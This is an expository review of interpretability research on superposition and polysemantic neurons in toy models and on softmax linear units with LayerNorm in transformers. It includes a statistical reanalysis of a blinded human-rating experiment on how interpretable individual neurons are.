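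The pentagon introduces positive interference, which ReLU alone cannot remove. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature at strength 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour. A bias of −0.31 cancels this but also lowers the active feature's own output to 0.69. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* points out that ReLU makes this loss easy to correct, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Scaling the weights by 1.2 and the bias by 1.45 brings the output back to 1, though features weaker than 0.31 still disappear. GELU can't be rescaled this way, because its dip sits at a fixed distance from zero. The same paper proves that a ReLU model of this kind can recover exactly which features are active, for both random and worst-case sets.

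Elhage and colleagues mapped when sharing occurs by training models with two features and one dimension. They varied the sparsity and made the second feature between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The second feature was ignored, shared the dimension with the first, or occupied it alone, and the borders between these states were sharp. A calculation that compared the loss of the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) predicted a similar map.

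These results concern only superposition. The model applies its activation function to the outputs rather than h, so one could rotate h freely, and its entries are not neurons in the strict sense. Studying whether neurons become polysemantic requires a model with a nonlinearity in the hidden layer.

### Computing absolute values with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues first added a ReLU to the hidden layer of a model with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 models at each sparsity level and examined the one with the lowest loss. When features were present at least half of the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each of the ten features had its own pair of neurons, so all ten possible pairs were used. But the hidden ReLU wasn't useful for this task, because copying the features is a linear operation. When the models had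 hidden biases, these became positive during training, so the neurons behaved linearly.

A better test is a task that requires the nonlinearity. The features now range from −1 to 1, and the network has to output the absolute value of each:

y′ = ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x) + b)

Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value of one feature exactly. With three features and six neurons, the network learned that solution. Elhage and colleagues then used 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to give only 20 features their own pair. The neurons remained monosemantic when features were present 30% of the time. A few were slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. Sparse features can therefore share the neurons that perform a computation as well as the space that stores its results.

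The network limited interference with an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 for feature 1 and −1/2 for feature 2, and output weights of 1/2 and 2. If feature 1 is at 1, the neuron fires at 2 and adds the correct value of 1 to output 1, but it also adds a false 4 to output 2. If feature 2 is at −1, the neuron fires at 0.5, which adds the correct 1 to output 2 and only 0.25 to output 1. Nearly all of the interference therefore falls on output 2. A second neuron responds to feature 1 and inhibits output 2 strongly enough to bring its total below zero, which the output ReLU then sets to zero.

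GELU could do this last step almost as well. It turns −1 into −0.16 but −3 into −0.004, so a network can remove a false signal by making it negative enough. The difference between ReLU and GELU in the two-feature example therefore overstates how much GELU would hinder superposition in a network with room for inhibition.

At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several others. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, while weaker ones would come from a mix of features. Elhage and colleagues noted that these neurons resemble language model neurons that look interpretable only on their top examples.

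Computing new features requires a wider layer than storing existing ones. Shi and colleagues review a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that compute logical ANDs of pairs of features. A layer can store the results of d ANDs in a number of dimensions that grows only with log d, provided that few are true at once. But a network of fixed depth and precision that is flexible enough to compute any ordered list of d ANDs needs a width of at least roughly √d. This bound is still well below one neuron per AND, so the theory gives no reason to expect that computing new features forces a layer's neurons to become monosemantic.

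### Capacity, and why sparse features share

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explained the three states as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = |W_i|⁴ / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Capacity is the share of a dimension that a feature gets. It is 1 for a feature at right angles to all others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair, 2/3 in the triangle and 2/5 in the pentagon. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions.

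Whether features share dimensions depends on how much each addition of capacity to a feature lowers the loss. If these gains shrink as the feature gets more capacity, the best solution spreads capacity over several features. If they grow, each feature should get a whole dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for neurons that square their input. The target is a single number, y = Σ_i v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and the network adds up the squared activations of fewer neurons than there are features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error is

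(k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_(i≠j) (W_i·W_j)²

Here k is the kurtosis, the average of x⁴. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most of the variation comes from rare large values. Only the first sum, the loss from representing features badly, grows with k.

With a single neuron and two features of importance 1 and kurtosis k, the loss is k − 1 if the neuron represents only one feature. If it represents both equally, the lowest possible loss is 4(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is smaller exactly when k is greater than 3. Scherlis and colleagues found the same threshold for any number of features. They showed that every feature gets a whole dimension or none when kurtosis is 3 or less, and that features of intermediate importance share dimensions when it is above 3.

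Sparse features easily exceed the kurtosis threshold of 3. If a feature is nonzero with probability p, and uniformly distributed around zero when it is nonzero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 1%, the kurtosis is 180, and the loss in the two-feature example is 179 without sharing and about 4 with it.

Squaring supports superposition here, although it failed badly in the autoencoder, because this task requires the network to report only the total. A shared neuron computes (x₁ − x₂)², which equals x₁² + x₂² whenever one of the features is zero. The network can use this value without identifying which feature was active. Whether an activation function is good or bad for superposition therefore depends on what later layers must compute from the neurons.

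Scherlis and colleagues also ran experiments comparing quadratic, ReLU and GELU versions of both models. They mapped how much capacity one feature received as its sparsity and relative importance varied. Their own model had six features and three neurons, and the autoencoder compressed six features into three or five dimensions.

In their own model, the map had the same general shape for all three functions. At mild sparsity, a feature jumped from no capacity to a full dimension as its importance rose. At higher sparsity, there was a range of importance in between where it shared dimensions with other features. The two tasks differed more noticeably. In the autoencoder, capacity stayed near 1/2 over a large region, presumably because features formed opposite pairs, whereas in the computing model it changed smoothly. This difference affects interpretability, because a suitable choice of axes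 can reduce opposite pairs to two features per neuron, while the computing model's shared features spread over many neurons under any choice of axes.

This is decent evidence that replacing ReLU with GELU does not eliminate superposition when features are sparse. It is weaker evidence about smaller effects, because Scherlis and colleagues changed the task along with the activation function in their own model. Their GELU network had to compute a sum of GELUs, and their ReLU network a sum of ReLUs.

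### Equal loss, different neurons

Capacity describes the best solution, but training may be able to reach several equally good ones. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) created 512 features and compressed them into a 64-dimensional input with a fixed random matrix. In the main task, a network with one hidden layer had to recover the features. Each feature was present in one in 64 examples, so an example contained eight features on average. The hidden layer usually had 1,024 neurons, enough for each feature to have its own.

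Jermyn and colleagues switched on one feature at a time at strength 1 and recorded each neuron's response. A neuron's monosemanticity ratio is its largest response divided by the sum of its positive responses to all features. A neuron that fires at 10 for one feature, at 2 for another and at zero for the rest has a ratio of 10/12, or 0.83. One that fires equally for all 512 features has a ratio of 0.002. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if its ratio was above 0.999, a strict but arbitrary cutoff.

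ReLU networks that differed only in their learning rate, the size of the steps taken in training, reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low learning rates, many neurons fired for most of the features. At the highest, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons with ratios between 0.9 and 0.999. Polysemantic neurons were therefore unnecessary for good performance in this task, and the activation function alone did not determine whether they appeared.

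The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the polysemantic ones had positive biases. With eight features squeezed into 64 dimensions, each neuron receives small false signals from features it does not represent. A negative bias acts as a threshold that keeps the neuron silent unless its own feature is fairly strong. To use this in training, Jermyn and colleagues started all biases near −1, which silenced every neuron, and then slowly shrank the biases towards zero until the neurons began to fire and learn. They stopped shrinking them halfway through training. This produced mostly monosemantic representations at every learning rate they tried, with comparable loss.

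Even these networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons. There were 33 for 32 input dimensions, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128. Together, these neurons computed a nearly linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to its feature's apparent strength. This was useful because it compensated for the threshold, which would otherwise make the network output zero for every weak feature.

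The effect of the negative starting bias on performance depended on the number of neurons.

| Neurons for 512 features | Loss compared with ordinary starting biases |
|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | No visible difference |
| 256 to 512 | Slightly worse |
| More than 512 | Slightly better |

Wider layers also had more monosemantic neurons in total, although the share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at about one neuron per feature. Wider layers need more computation, which Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce by removing connections at random. This raised the loss so much that ordinary narrower layers did better for the same amount of computation. Width also didn't help once the data became dense. Almost no monosemantic neurons remained when an average example contained about twice as many features as the input had dimensions.

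GELU networks could also become highly monosemantic, but only under a modified procedure. Any sufficiently negative starting bias worked for ReLU, whereas the share of monosemantic GELU neurons peaked sharply at a starting bias of about −1, just below the input where GELU reaches its minimum. The initial weights also had to be small enough for the bias to matter. The ratio favours GELU because it ignores negative responses, so a GELU neuron that fires for one feature and outputs −0.16 for the other 511 still has a ratio of 1. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but they stopped without clear results because the networks behaved so differently.

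When the networks had to compute absolute values, the more monosemantic ones had lower loss rather than equal loss. They were also harder to obtain, because a negative starting bias worked reliably only if the biases shrank slowly. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that this task takes longer to learn, so a bias that shrinks quickly becomes too small before the neurons have specialized. Because their method requires tuning even on artificial data, it is unlikely to work unchanged on a language model.

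### How chance collisions survive

If equally good solutions exist, the random initial weights can determine which one the network learns, as happens when two features collide on one neuron. Lecomte and colleagues traced such collisions to noise in the neurons and to L1 regularization, which penalizes the total absolute activity of the hidden layer.

The collisions occur in a version of the 2022 autoencoder with this penalty. The pressure to represent a feature increases each of its weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty reduces every weight by the same amount. Large weights grow and small ones vanish until each feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one for which its initial weight was largest. If two features depend on the same neuron with weights of the same sign, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing one of them. If the signs are opposite, the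 output ReLU removes the false signal, as in the two-feature example, and the features continue to share the neuron.

About half of the collisions should therefore survive, leaving roughly n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons for n features and m neurons, or 64 when there are 256 of each. The ReLU is part of the cause, since it keeps the surviving collisions from increasing the loss. If the outputs were squared instead, features with opposite signs would interfere as badly as features with equal signs.

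The L1 penalty helps in some toy models but not in others. Elhage and colleagues could easily eliminate superposition in theirs by penalizing hidden activity, but this raised the loss. Jermyn and colleagues found that the best L1 penalty produced about as many monosemantic neurons as their negative biases did. In the collision experiments, however, the same penalty makes accidental sharing permanent, probably because two features are never active together there, whereas Jermyn and colleagues' examples had eight active features on average.

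The hidden layer in the collision model has no activation function, so the penalty causes features to line up with neurons. Activation functions can also cause this alignment, as Bird showed by moving their special directions away from the neuron axes. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) follows up by isolating the activation function's direct influence, and links the clustering of representations to functions that treat some directions differently from others. Bird also suggests that different parts of a network may favor conflicting directions, which would explain why alignment in ordinary networks is imperfect. The optimizer, the regularization and the other layers may then counteract the effect of a new activation function.

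### Squared error and known features

Most of these experiments score the network by squared error, and a different loss can reverse the result. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute over a network with 50 ReLU neurons that had to compute ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. In the first experiment, the network reached a lower loss than it could have by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A later study traced this advantage to the network's design, which had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

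*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) then trained the network on the clean task. Under squared error, the network still ignored half of the features. With the fourth power of the error as the loss, it spread its neurons over all of them. Shi and colleagues report that each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features.

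The exponent in the loss can affect whether features share neurons. Suppose a network can either ignore one of two features, with an error of 1 on that feature and none on the other, or share a neuron between them, with an error of 0.75 on each. Under squared error the totals are 1 and 1.13, so ignoring a feature is better. Under the fourth power they are 1 and 0.63, so sharing is better. With ReLU throughout, changing only the loss turned a solution with dedicated neurons into a heavily polysemantic one.

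The kurtosis threshold of 3 also depends on the use of squared error, because squaring the error of a sum of squares introduces the fourth power of x. The equal-loss solutions have equal squared error, but their losses might differ under another measure. Language models instead minimize cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Sharing may reduce cross-entropy in cases where it does not reduce squared error. The arithmetic of the two-feature example depends less on the choice of loss, because ReLU turns −1 into 0 under any loss.

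All the measurements also require a complete list of features. Calculating capacity requires knowing the direction of every feature, and calculating the monosemanticity ratio requires activating each feature alone, which is impossible with ordinary text. A sparse autoencoder could supply an estimated list for a language model, but errors in that list would affect the ratio. If the autoencoder had split one feature into two equal halves, a perfectly monosemantic neuron for that feature would have a ratio of 0.5.

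## How softmax linear units work, and what layer normalization undoes

Designers can't assign a language model's features to neurons in advance because they don't have a complete list of those features. They can instead choose an architecture that discourages the model from spreading a feature over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues designed the softmax linear unit (SoLU) to do this and trained transformers with up to 50 billion parameters using it. SoLU alone made the models markedly worse at predicting text. Adding an extra LayerNorm fixed that, but probably partly by allowing superposition again.

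### From GELU to SoLU

In Hendrycks and Gimpel's approximation of GELU, x·sigmoid(1.7x), the sigmoid is a softmax over two numbers, one of which is always zero:

sigmoid(x) = e^x / (e^x + e^0)

A GELU neuron therefore competes only with a fixed value of zero. SoLU replaces the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer, so that each neuron competes with the others:

SoLU(x)_i = x_i · e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j)

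Dropping the factor of 1.7 makes little difference, because a network can get the same effect by making its input weights 1.7 times larger and its output weights 1.7 times smaller.

Elhage and colleagues wanted this function to have three properties: competition between neurons, approximate sparsity and faster-than-linear growth. They illustrated these properties with three pre-activation vectors for a layer of four neurons. The table adds GELU for comparison.

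| Pre-activations | GELU | SoLU | Length before SoLU | Length after SoLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 5.83 | 2.69 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 4.00 | 3.79 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 2.00 | 0.50 |

The vector (4, 1, 4, 1) demonstrates competition and sparsity. SoLU increases the ratio of the strong activations to the weak ones from 4 to 80. The sparsity is only approximate because the weak neurons keep a small activation. The two strong neurons also compete, so each has about half the activation it would have alone.

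The other two vectors show that SoLU shrinks a feature more when it is spread across neurons. The vector (4, 0, 0, 0) keeps 95% of its length, while (1, 1, 1, 1) keeps only 25%. Part of this difference arises because the first vector is longer. A fairer comparison is (2, 0, 0, 0), which has the same length as (1, 1, 1, 1) but leaves SoLU with a length of 1.42 instead of 0.50. A feature therefore reaches later layers almost three times as strongly if it uses one neuron instead of four.

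This advantage arises because a neuron's activation grows faster than linearly with its pre-activation. If the other three pre-activations are zero, raising a neuron's pre-activation from 1 to 2 triples its activation, from 0.48 to 1.42. The growth becomes nearly linear once the neuron receives most of the softmax weight.

In real layers, a neuron needs a much larger pre-activation to reach a similar activation. If a layer has 4,096 neurons and all but one are at zero, a pre-activation of 4 produces an activation of 0.05. A pre-activation of 8 produces 3.4, and 12 produces 11.7. Under GELU, the neuron's activation would be close to 4, 8 or 12 regardless of the layer's width.

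### The loss in performance and the repair

In preliminary experiments, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The drop in performance was worse for larger models. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the superposition hypothesis predicts such a drop.

Elhage and colleagues then added an extra LayerNorm between SoLU and the layer's output weights, originally hoping it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this fix, SoLU models performed about as well as ordinary ones at every size from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each matched an ordinary model between 5% smaller and 5% larger, usually a difference of about 0.01 in a loss of 1.6 to 3. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, with no consistent trend across the other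 tasks. Training slowed by less than 1%. They reused the ordinary models' training settings without tuning them for SoLU, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate SoLU's performance.

The SoLU researchers later came to believe that at least part of the performance improvement from LayerNorm came from superposition. They thought features that SoLU had reduced to small activations could still pass through the layer because LayerNorm made them large again. They described the improvement as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity.

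The original explanation, poor activation scaling, may still account for some of the recovery. In a wide layer, SoLU produces very small activations unless a few neurons receive large inputs, which could slow training even in a network with no superposition. Larger models have wider layers, so poor scaling might also explain why their performance dropped more. The recovery would be stronger evidence for superposition if correcting the scale alone did not produce it.

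### Why the softmax denominator cancels

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. If every entry is first multiplied by the same positive number a, the mean and the standard deviation also grow by a factor of a. The result is therefore unchanged:

(a·v − a·mean(v)) / (a·std(v)) = (v − mean(v)) / std(v)

The softmax denominator is a number of this kind. It is positive, and it is the same for every neuron in the layer. With Z = Σ_j e^(x_j), and with multiplication and exponentials applied entry by entry,

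LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x·e^x / Z) = LN(x·e^x)

The learned scale and shift come after this step, so they do not affect the result. The identity omits the small constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero. This constant matters only when the activations are very small.

So the denominator has no effect on what the network computes once the extra LayerNorm is added. It does affect the activations that Elhage and colleagues interpreted, because they took them from before that LayerNorm. The following table shows the difference for a neuron whose pre-activation stays at 2 while its neighbour's changes.

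| Pre-activations | Neuron 1 before LayerNorm | Neuron 1 after LayerNorm, minus the value of a neuron at zero |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 1.42 | 2.31 |
| (2, 2, 0, 0) | 0.88 | 2.00 |
| (2, 4, 0, 0) | 0.23 | 0.16 |

When the second neuron's pre-activation rises from 0 to 2, the first neuron's SoLU activation, which researchers read, falls by 38%, but its value after LayerNorm, which the network uses, falls by only 13%. When the second neuron's pre-activation reaches 4, both values are close to zero. But x·e^x is 14.8 for the first neuron in every row, so LayerNorm causes all of the change in the last column. It divides each neuron's value by a measure of the whole layer's activity, much like divisive normalization in the visual cortex.

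The denominator can't influence what the neurons learn either. Two networks that compute the same function of the same weights have the same gradients, so training changes their weights in the same way, apart from rounding. Elhage and colleagues remarked that, numerical problems aside, one could train a model with x·e^x and switch to SoLU afterwards.

This changes the explanation of why SoLU might work. Softmax competition suppresses spread-out features in the version without the extra LayerNorm, which performed badly. In the version with it, the function before LayerNorm is effectively x·e^x, which acts on each neuron separately, as GELU does. A GELU model with the same extra LayerNorm would also have competition between neurons. SoLU differs from that model mainly in how steeply x·e^x grows, from 2.7 at an input of 1 to 14.8 at 2 and 218 at 4. If SoLU's neurons are more monosemantic than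 that model's, this steepness is the likely cause.

### How superposition passes through LayerNorm

One feature might drive a single neuron, with pre-activations (4, 0, 0, 0), while another drives two neurons more weakly, with pre-activations (1, 1, 0, 0).

| | One-neuron feature | Two-neuron feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) |
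| Length after SoLU | 3.79 | 0.52 |
| After LayerNorm, before its scale and shift | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| Length after LayerNorm | 2 | 2 |

SoLU makes the one-neuron feature more than seven times as strong as the spread-out one, and LayerNorm then makes them equal. Before its learned scale and shift, LayerNorm gives every vector the same length, the square root of the number of neurons, unless all the entries are the same. This also removes the difference in length that existed before SoLU. A feature that is the only one present therefore no longer loses strength by being spread out.

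This is enough for superposition. Suppose each of the four neurons has a feature that drives it at 4, and each of the six possible pairs of neurons has a feature that drives both at 1. The four neurons then represent ten features. To detect one of them, a later layer can take the dot product of the normalized vector with that feature's normalized vector. The result is 4 if the feature is present and at most 2.31 if any other single feature is present instead. A bias of −3 followed by a ReLU can therefore tell all ten apart, as long as they occur one at a time.

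The same method fails without LayerNorm. A detector for the first pair, with weights (1, 1, −1, −1), gives 0.73 for its own feature but 3.79 for the feature that belongs to neuron 1 alone. Larger output weights don't help, because they increase both numbers by the same factor. LayerNorm helps because it amplifies a token's activations more when they are weaker.

All four neurons in this example are polysemantic, since each responds to its own feature and to three pairs. But a neuron's activation before LayerNorm is 3.79 for its own feature and only 0.37 for a pair, so it would look monosemantic to someone who examined only its strongest activations.

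### Two tiers of features

Elhage and colleagues proposed that real SoLU models contain something like two kinds of feature. Neuron-aligned features produce large activations on single neurons and dominate the layer whenever one is present. The other features are spread over many neurons as small activations. They have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is present, because LayerNorm then scales them up.

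In the four-neuron example, if the pair feature on neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature on neuron 3, the pre-activations are (1, 1, 4, 0). After LayerNorm, neurons 1 and 2 are only 0.03 above neuron 4, compared with 2.00 when the pair feature occurs alone, so a later layer would have great difficulty detecting the pair feature.

In their larger models, Elhage and colleagues divided the softmax and the LayerNorm into blocks of neurons, so that each processor could work on its own block. A neuron-aligned feature then suppresses spread-out features only within its block, which should make it easier for both kinds to coexist. In informal experiments, the blocks had no substantial effect on performance or interpretability.

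The forum post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* asks which features become neuron-aligned, and whether they are the most common or important ones. The hypothesis doesn't settle this, but the arithmetic suggests that a feature benefits most from its own neuron if the network needs to detect it alongside other strong features. A rare feature that usually occurs without strong competitors would lose less by being spread across several neurons. If so, researchers might find the network's most frequently used features on single neurons but miss many of the rare ones.

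Elhage and colleagues found some support for hidden features, as weak activations in their examples fitted a neuron's apparent meaning less often after LayerNorm than before it. Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) ran an outside test at a hackathon, reported in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*. They used a one-layer SoLU model, where MLP neurons affect the output directly. They took the weakest 10% of activations before LayerNorm, removed the corresponding values after it, and measured the change in loss. They found no group of weak activations with unusually large effects, and so no evidence of hidden features.

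This result does little to undermine the hypothesis, because if a feature is spread over hundreds of neurons, no single neuron needs to have a large effect. Bagiński and colleagues also looked for tokens where the layer as a whole mattered but no neuron stood out, and LayerNorm did not seem to amplify these more than random tokens. They measured amplification as the ratio of the mean value after LayerNorm to the mean value before it. Since LayerNorm sets the mean of each vector to zero before applying its learned scale and shift, this ratio could easily miss the amplification. They warned that they had not checked their results carefully, and they left the question open.

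A different experiment suggests that SoLU layers may still carry less information than GELU layers. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another, training only a linear map between them. In models with three and four layers, feeding a SoLU model's residual stream into a GELU model always gave a higher loss than the reverse. They conjectured that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers.

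That would fit a repair that brings back only part of the lost superposition, but the later layers of SoLU models may also just adapt better to a linear map. The halves of a SoLU model were easier to rejoin to each other than the halves of a GELU model. Ease of fitting can't explain everything, though, because both mixed combinations did worse than rejoining a GELU model to itself. The models had at most 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues did not know whether the difference would persist in much larger ones.

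Whether the neuron-aligned tier counts as monosemantic depends on how strictly one defines the word. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, would probably apply it to a neuron that activates very strongly for one feature and slightly for many others. This standard is reasonable if the slight activations are noise, but in a SoLU model they may represent features that the network needs. Their size before LayerNorm doesn't reliably indicate their effect.

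Elhage and colleagues called SoLU a double-edged sword for this reason. It makes some features much easier to study, but the others may become harder to find than in an ordinary model, and anyone who looks only at SoLU activations could wrongly believe they have found every feature. A commenter on the forum post argues that a model that only appears interpretable is more dangerous than one that plainly is not. Elhage and colleagues still judged SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand many features they could not identify before, including in the first MLP layer, where they had made very little progress.

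In 2026, Barez and colleagues still listed the smuggling of superposed features through LayerNorm as the main limitation of SoLU. They inferred that training may still favor superposition when only one part of a network is constrained. They therefore argued for constraining the whole network, for example by forcing most of its weights to be exactly zero.

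## Human ratings of neurons in SoLU and GELU language models

The main evidence that SoLU makes neurons easier to understand is a single experiment from 2022. Three of the researchers who designed SoLU rated 660 neurons without knowing which model each one came from. They found a clear pattern in many more SoLU neurons than GELU neurons, except in the largest model.

### The blinded comparison

Elhage and colleagues trained pairs of models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. One model in each pair was an ordinary transformer, and the other used SoLU with the extra LayerNorm. They drew 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models and from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU.

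The raters saw the neurons in random order and applied the test described earlier to each one. They had one to two minutes with about 20 passages, in which red shading showed where the neuron fired, with darker red for stronger firings. They looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. The rule could be narrow, such as the word "apple", or broad, such as any phrase relating to music.

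| Models | Ordinary | SoLU with extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

The control model came out about halfway between the ordinary 16-layer model and the SoLU one.

The models in each pair predicted text about equally well, differing by at most 5% in effective size. This similarity matters because a badly trained model can look more readable than a good one. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) describes eight copies of a 12-layer GELU model that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Five trained normally, and three ended up clearly worse at predicting text. Oskin scored the models on how well a neuron's weights reveal which inputs drive it. The five good models scored 34 to 38, while the three bad ones scored 41 to 49.

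### What 60 neurons per model can establish

If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of interpretable neurons in two samples of 60, the standard error of their difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/60)

The difference between the two models in each pair has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If SoLU had no effect, the observed difference would exceed two standard errors, or 18 points, only about one time in twenty.

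| Comparison | Gain from SoLU | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One typical smaller pair | 25 points | 8.8 | 8 to 42 |
| Four smaller pairs together | 25 points | 4.4 | 16 to 34 |
| The 64-layer pair | 9 points | 8.8 | −8 to 26 |

The 64-layer result amounts to 25 interpretable neurons with SoLU and 20 with GELU, which is compatible with no gain. The pooled gain in the smaller models is more than five standard errors from zero, so chance selection of neurons can't explain it.

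Whether the gain shrinks in large models is less certain. Elhage and colleagues describe a sharp transition around 50 billion parameters, but the gain there is only 16 points smaller than in the other models, with a standard error of about 10. The evidence for a change is stronger in the SoLU models alone, whose rate fell from about 60% to 42%, or about 2.5 standard errors.

Elhage and colleagues favour the explanation that neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater may not recognize within two minutes. If so, one might expect the ordinary model's rate to fall too, but it stayed at 33%. The explanation could still be right if the neurons that raters can interpret in ordinary models mostly represent simple concepts, whatever the model's size. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that something about deep models or their training may weaken SoLU's effect. Giving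 raters more time with the same 64-layer neurons would help distinguish these explanations.

The standard errors assume that the ratings are independent, but they may not be, because all 60 neurons from a model share a training run. Elhage and colleagues rated only one model of each kind at each size, so an unusual run would shift all of its ratings together. If the true share of interpretable neurons varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error for one pair would rise from 9 to 11 points, and the pooled standard error from 4.4 to 5.7. The pooled gain would still be over four standard errors. Oskin's five good models had a standard deviation of only about 2 points, although on a different measure of readability.

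Ratings by the same person are also correlated, because each rater has their own standard. The random order should have given each rater a similar mix of SoLU and ordinary neurons, so a lenient rater would raise the rates for both. But the calculation can't show how people outside the team would have judged the same neurons.

The control result is also imprecise. The control is the most direct test of whether SoLU's steepness matters, because the extra LayerNorm cancels SoLU's softmax denominator. A result halfway between 35% and 60% is about 12 points from each, or 1.4 standard errors. LayerNorm and steepness may each provide half of the benefit, but either could plausibly provide nearly all of it. Rating about 300 neurons from each of the three 16-layer models would have reduced the standard error to 4 points.

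### What the raters could and couldn't see

Blinding prevented the raters from deliberately favouring their own design, but it couldn't hide SoLU's effect on the shading. Suppose a neuron has a pre-activation of 4 for one word and 2 for an unrelated word in the same passage. Under GELU, its activations are 4.00 and 1.95, so the second word is about half as dark as the first. Under SoLU, if the softmax denominator is similar for both words, the second activation is about a fifteenth of the first, so the second word looks almost blank even though the neuron's input weights are the same.

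SoLU could therefore raise the ratings without moving any features onto separate neurons. The second word's activation also has less influence on later layers unless LayerNorm makes it larger again, so the effect isn't purely cosmetic. But it still weakens the 25-point gain as evidence that the networks learned different features.

A disagreement between the raters fits this concern. Two marked about 40% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the third marked about 20% and 60%. When they discussed this after unblinding the data, the third rater seemed to have a higher standard and to be less willing to ignore small activations. SoLU shrinks small activations, so a rater who pays attention to them should see a larger benefit. Elhage and colleagues thought a stricter definition might show a larger effect, but they didn't want to draw strong conclusions from one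 person's ratings.

The raters also saw few counterexamples, because they saw text on which a neuron did not fire only when it was in the same passages as the neuron's strong firings. A rater might therefore think a neuron detects phrases about music when it fires only on phrases about concerts. The rater's description would be too broad, but the neuron could still be monosemantic.

### What SoLU neurons revealed at different depths

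Elhage and colleagues also explored SoLU models informally and found many neurons of kinds they had been unable to find in ordinary models. The one-layer model allowed the best check on interpretations of neurons, because each neuron there affects the prediction directly (apart from LayerNorm). Judging by the passages that activated it, one neuron seemed to fire on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. Its output weights supported this interpretation, since they made mixed-case fragments more likely as the next token and common English words less likely.

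In the larger models, the neurons' roles changed with depth.

- Early neurons often turned tokens into meaningful units. One fired on "ing" when it completed "Trending". Three others fired on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none of them fired on it in English.
- Middle neurons represented more abstract ideas. One fired on numbers only when they counted people.
- Late neurons turned words back into tokens. One fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely next, as part of writing "stragglers".

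Early layers seemed to benefit most from SoLU, but the blinded ratings can't confirm this because they covered only 60 neurons from a 64-layer model, fewer than one per layer.

Elhage and colleagues also noticed that a neuron in a small model sometimes seemed to split into several in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers became separate neurons for individual hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Both kinds of neuron could pass the 80% rule, so the ratings don't measure how finely a model divides its concepts.

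These examples were selected from an unsystematic exploration that did not include a comparison with ordinary models. They show that SoLU models contain some very readable neurons, but not how common such neurons are.

### The "left/right" neuron

The raters looked at activations before the extra LayerNorm, which may make weak activations from other features large again. Elhage and colleagues investigated this by collecting passages across the whole range of a neuron's activations, both before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had a strong impression that many more passages failed to fit the neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before it, especially when the activation was weak.

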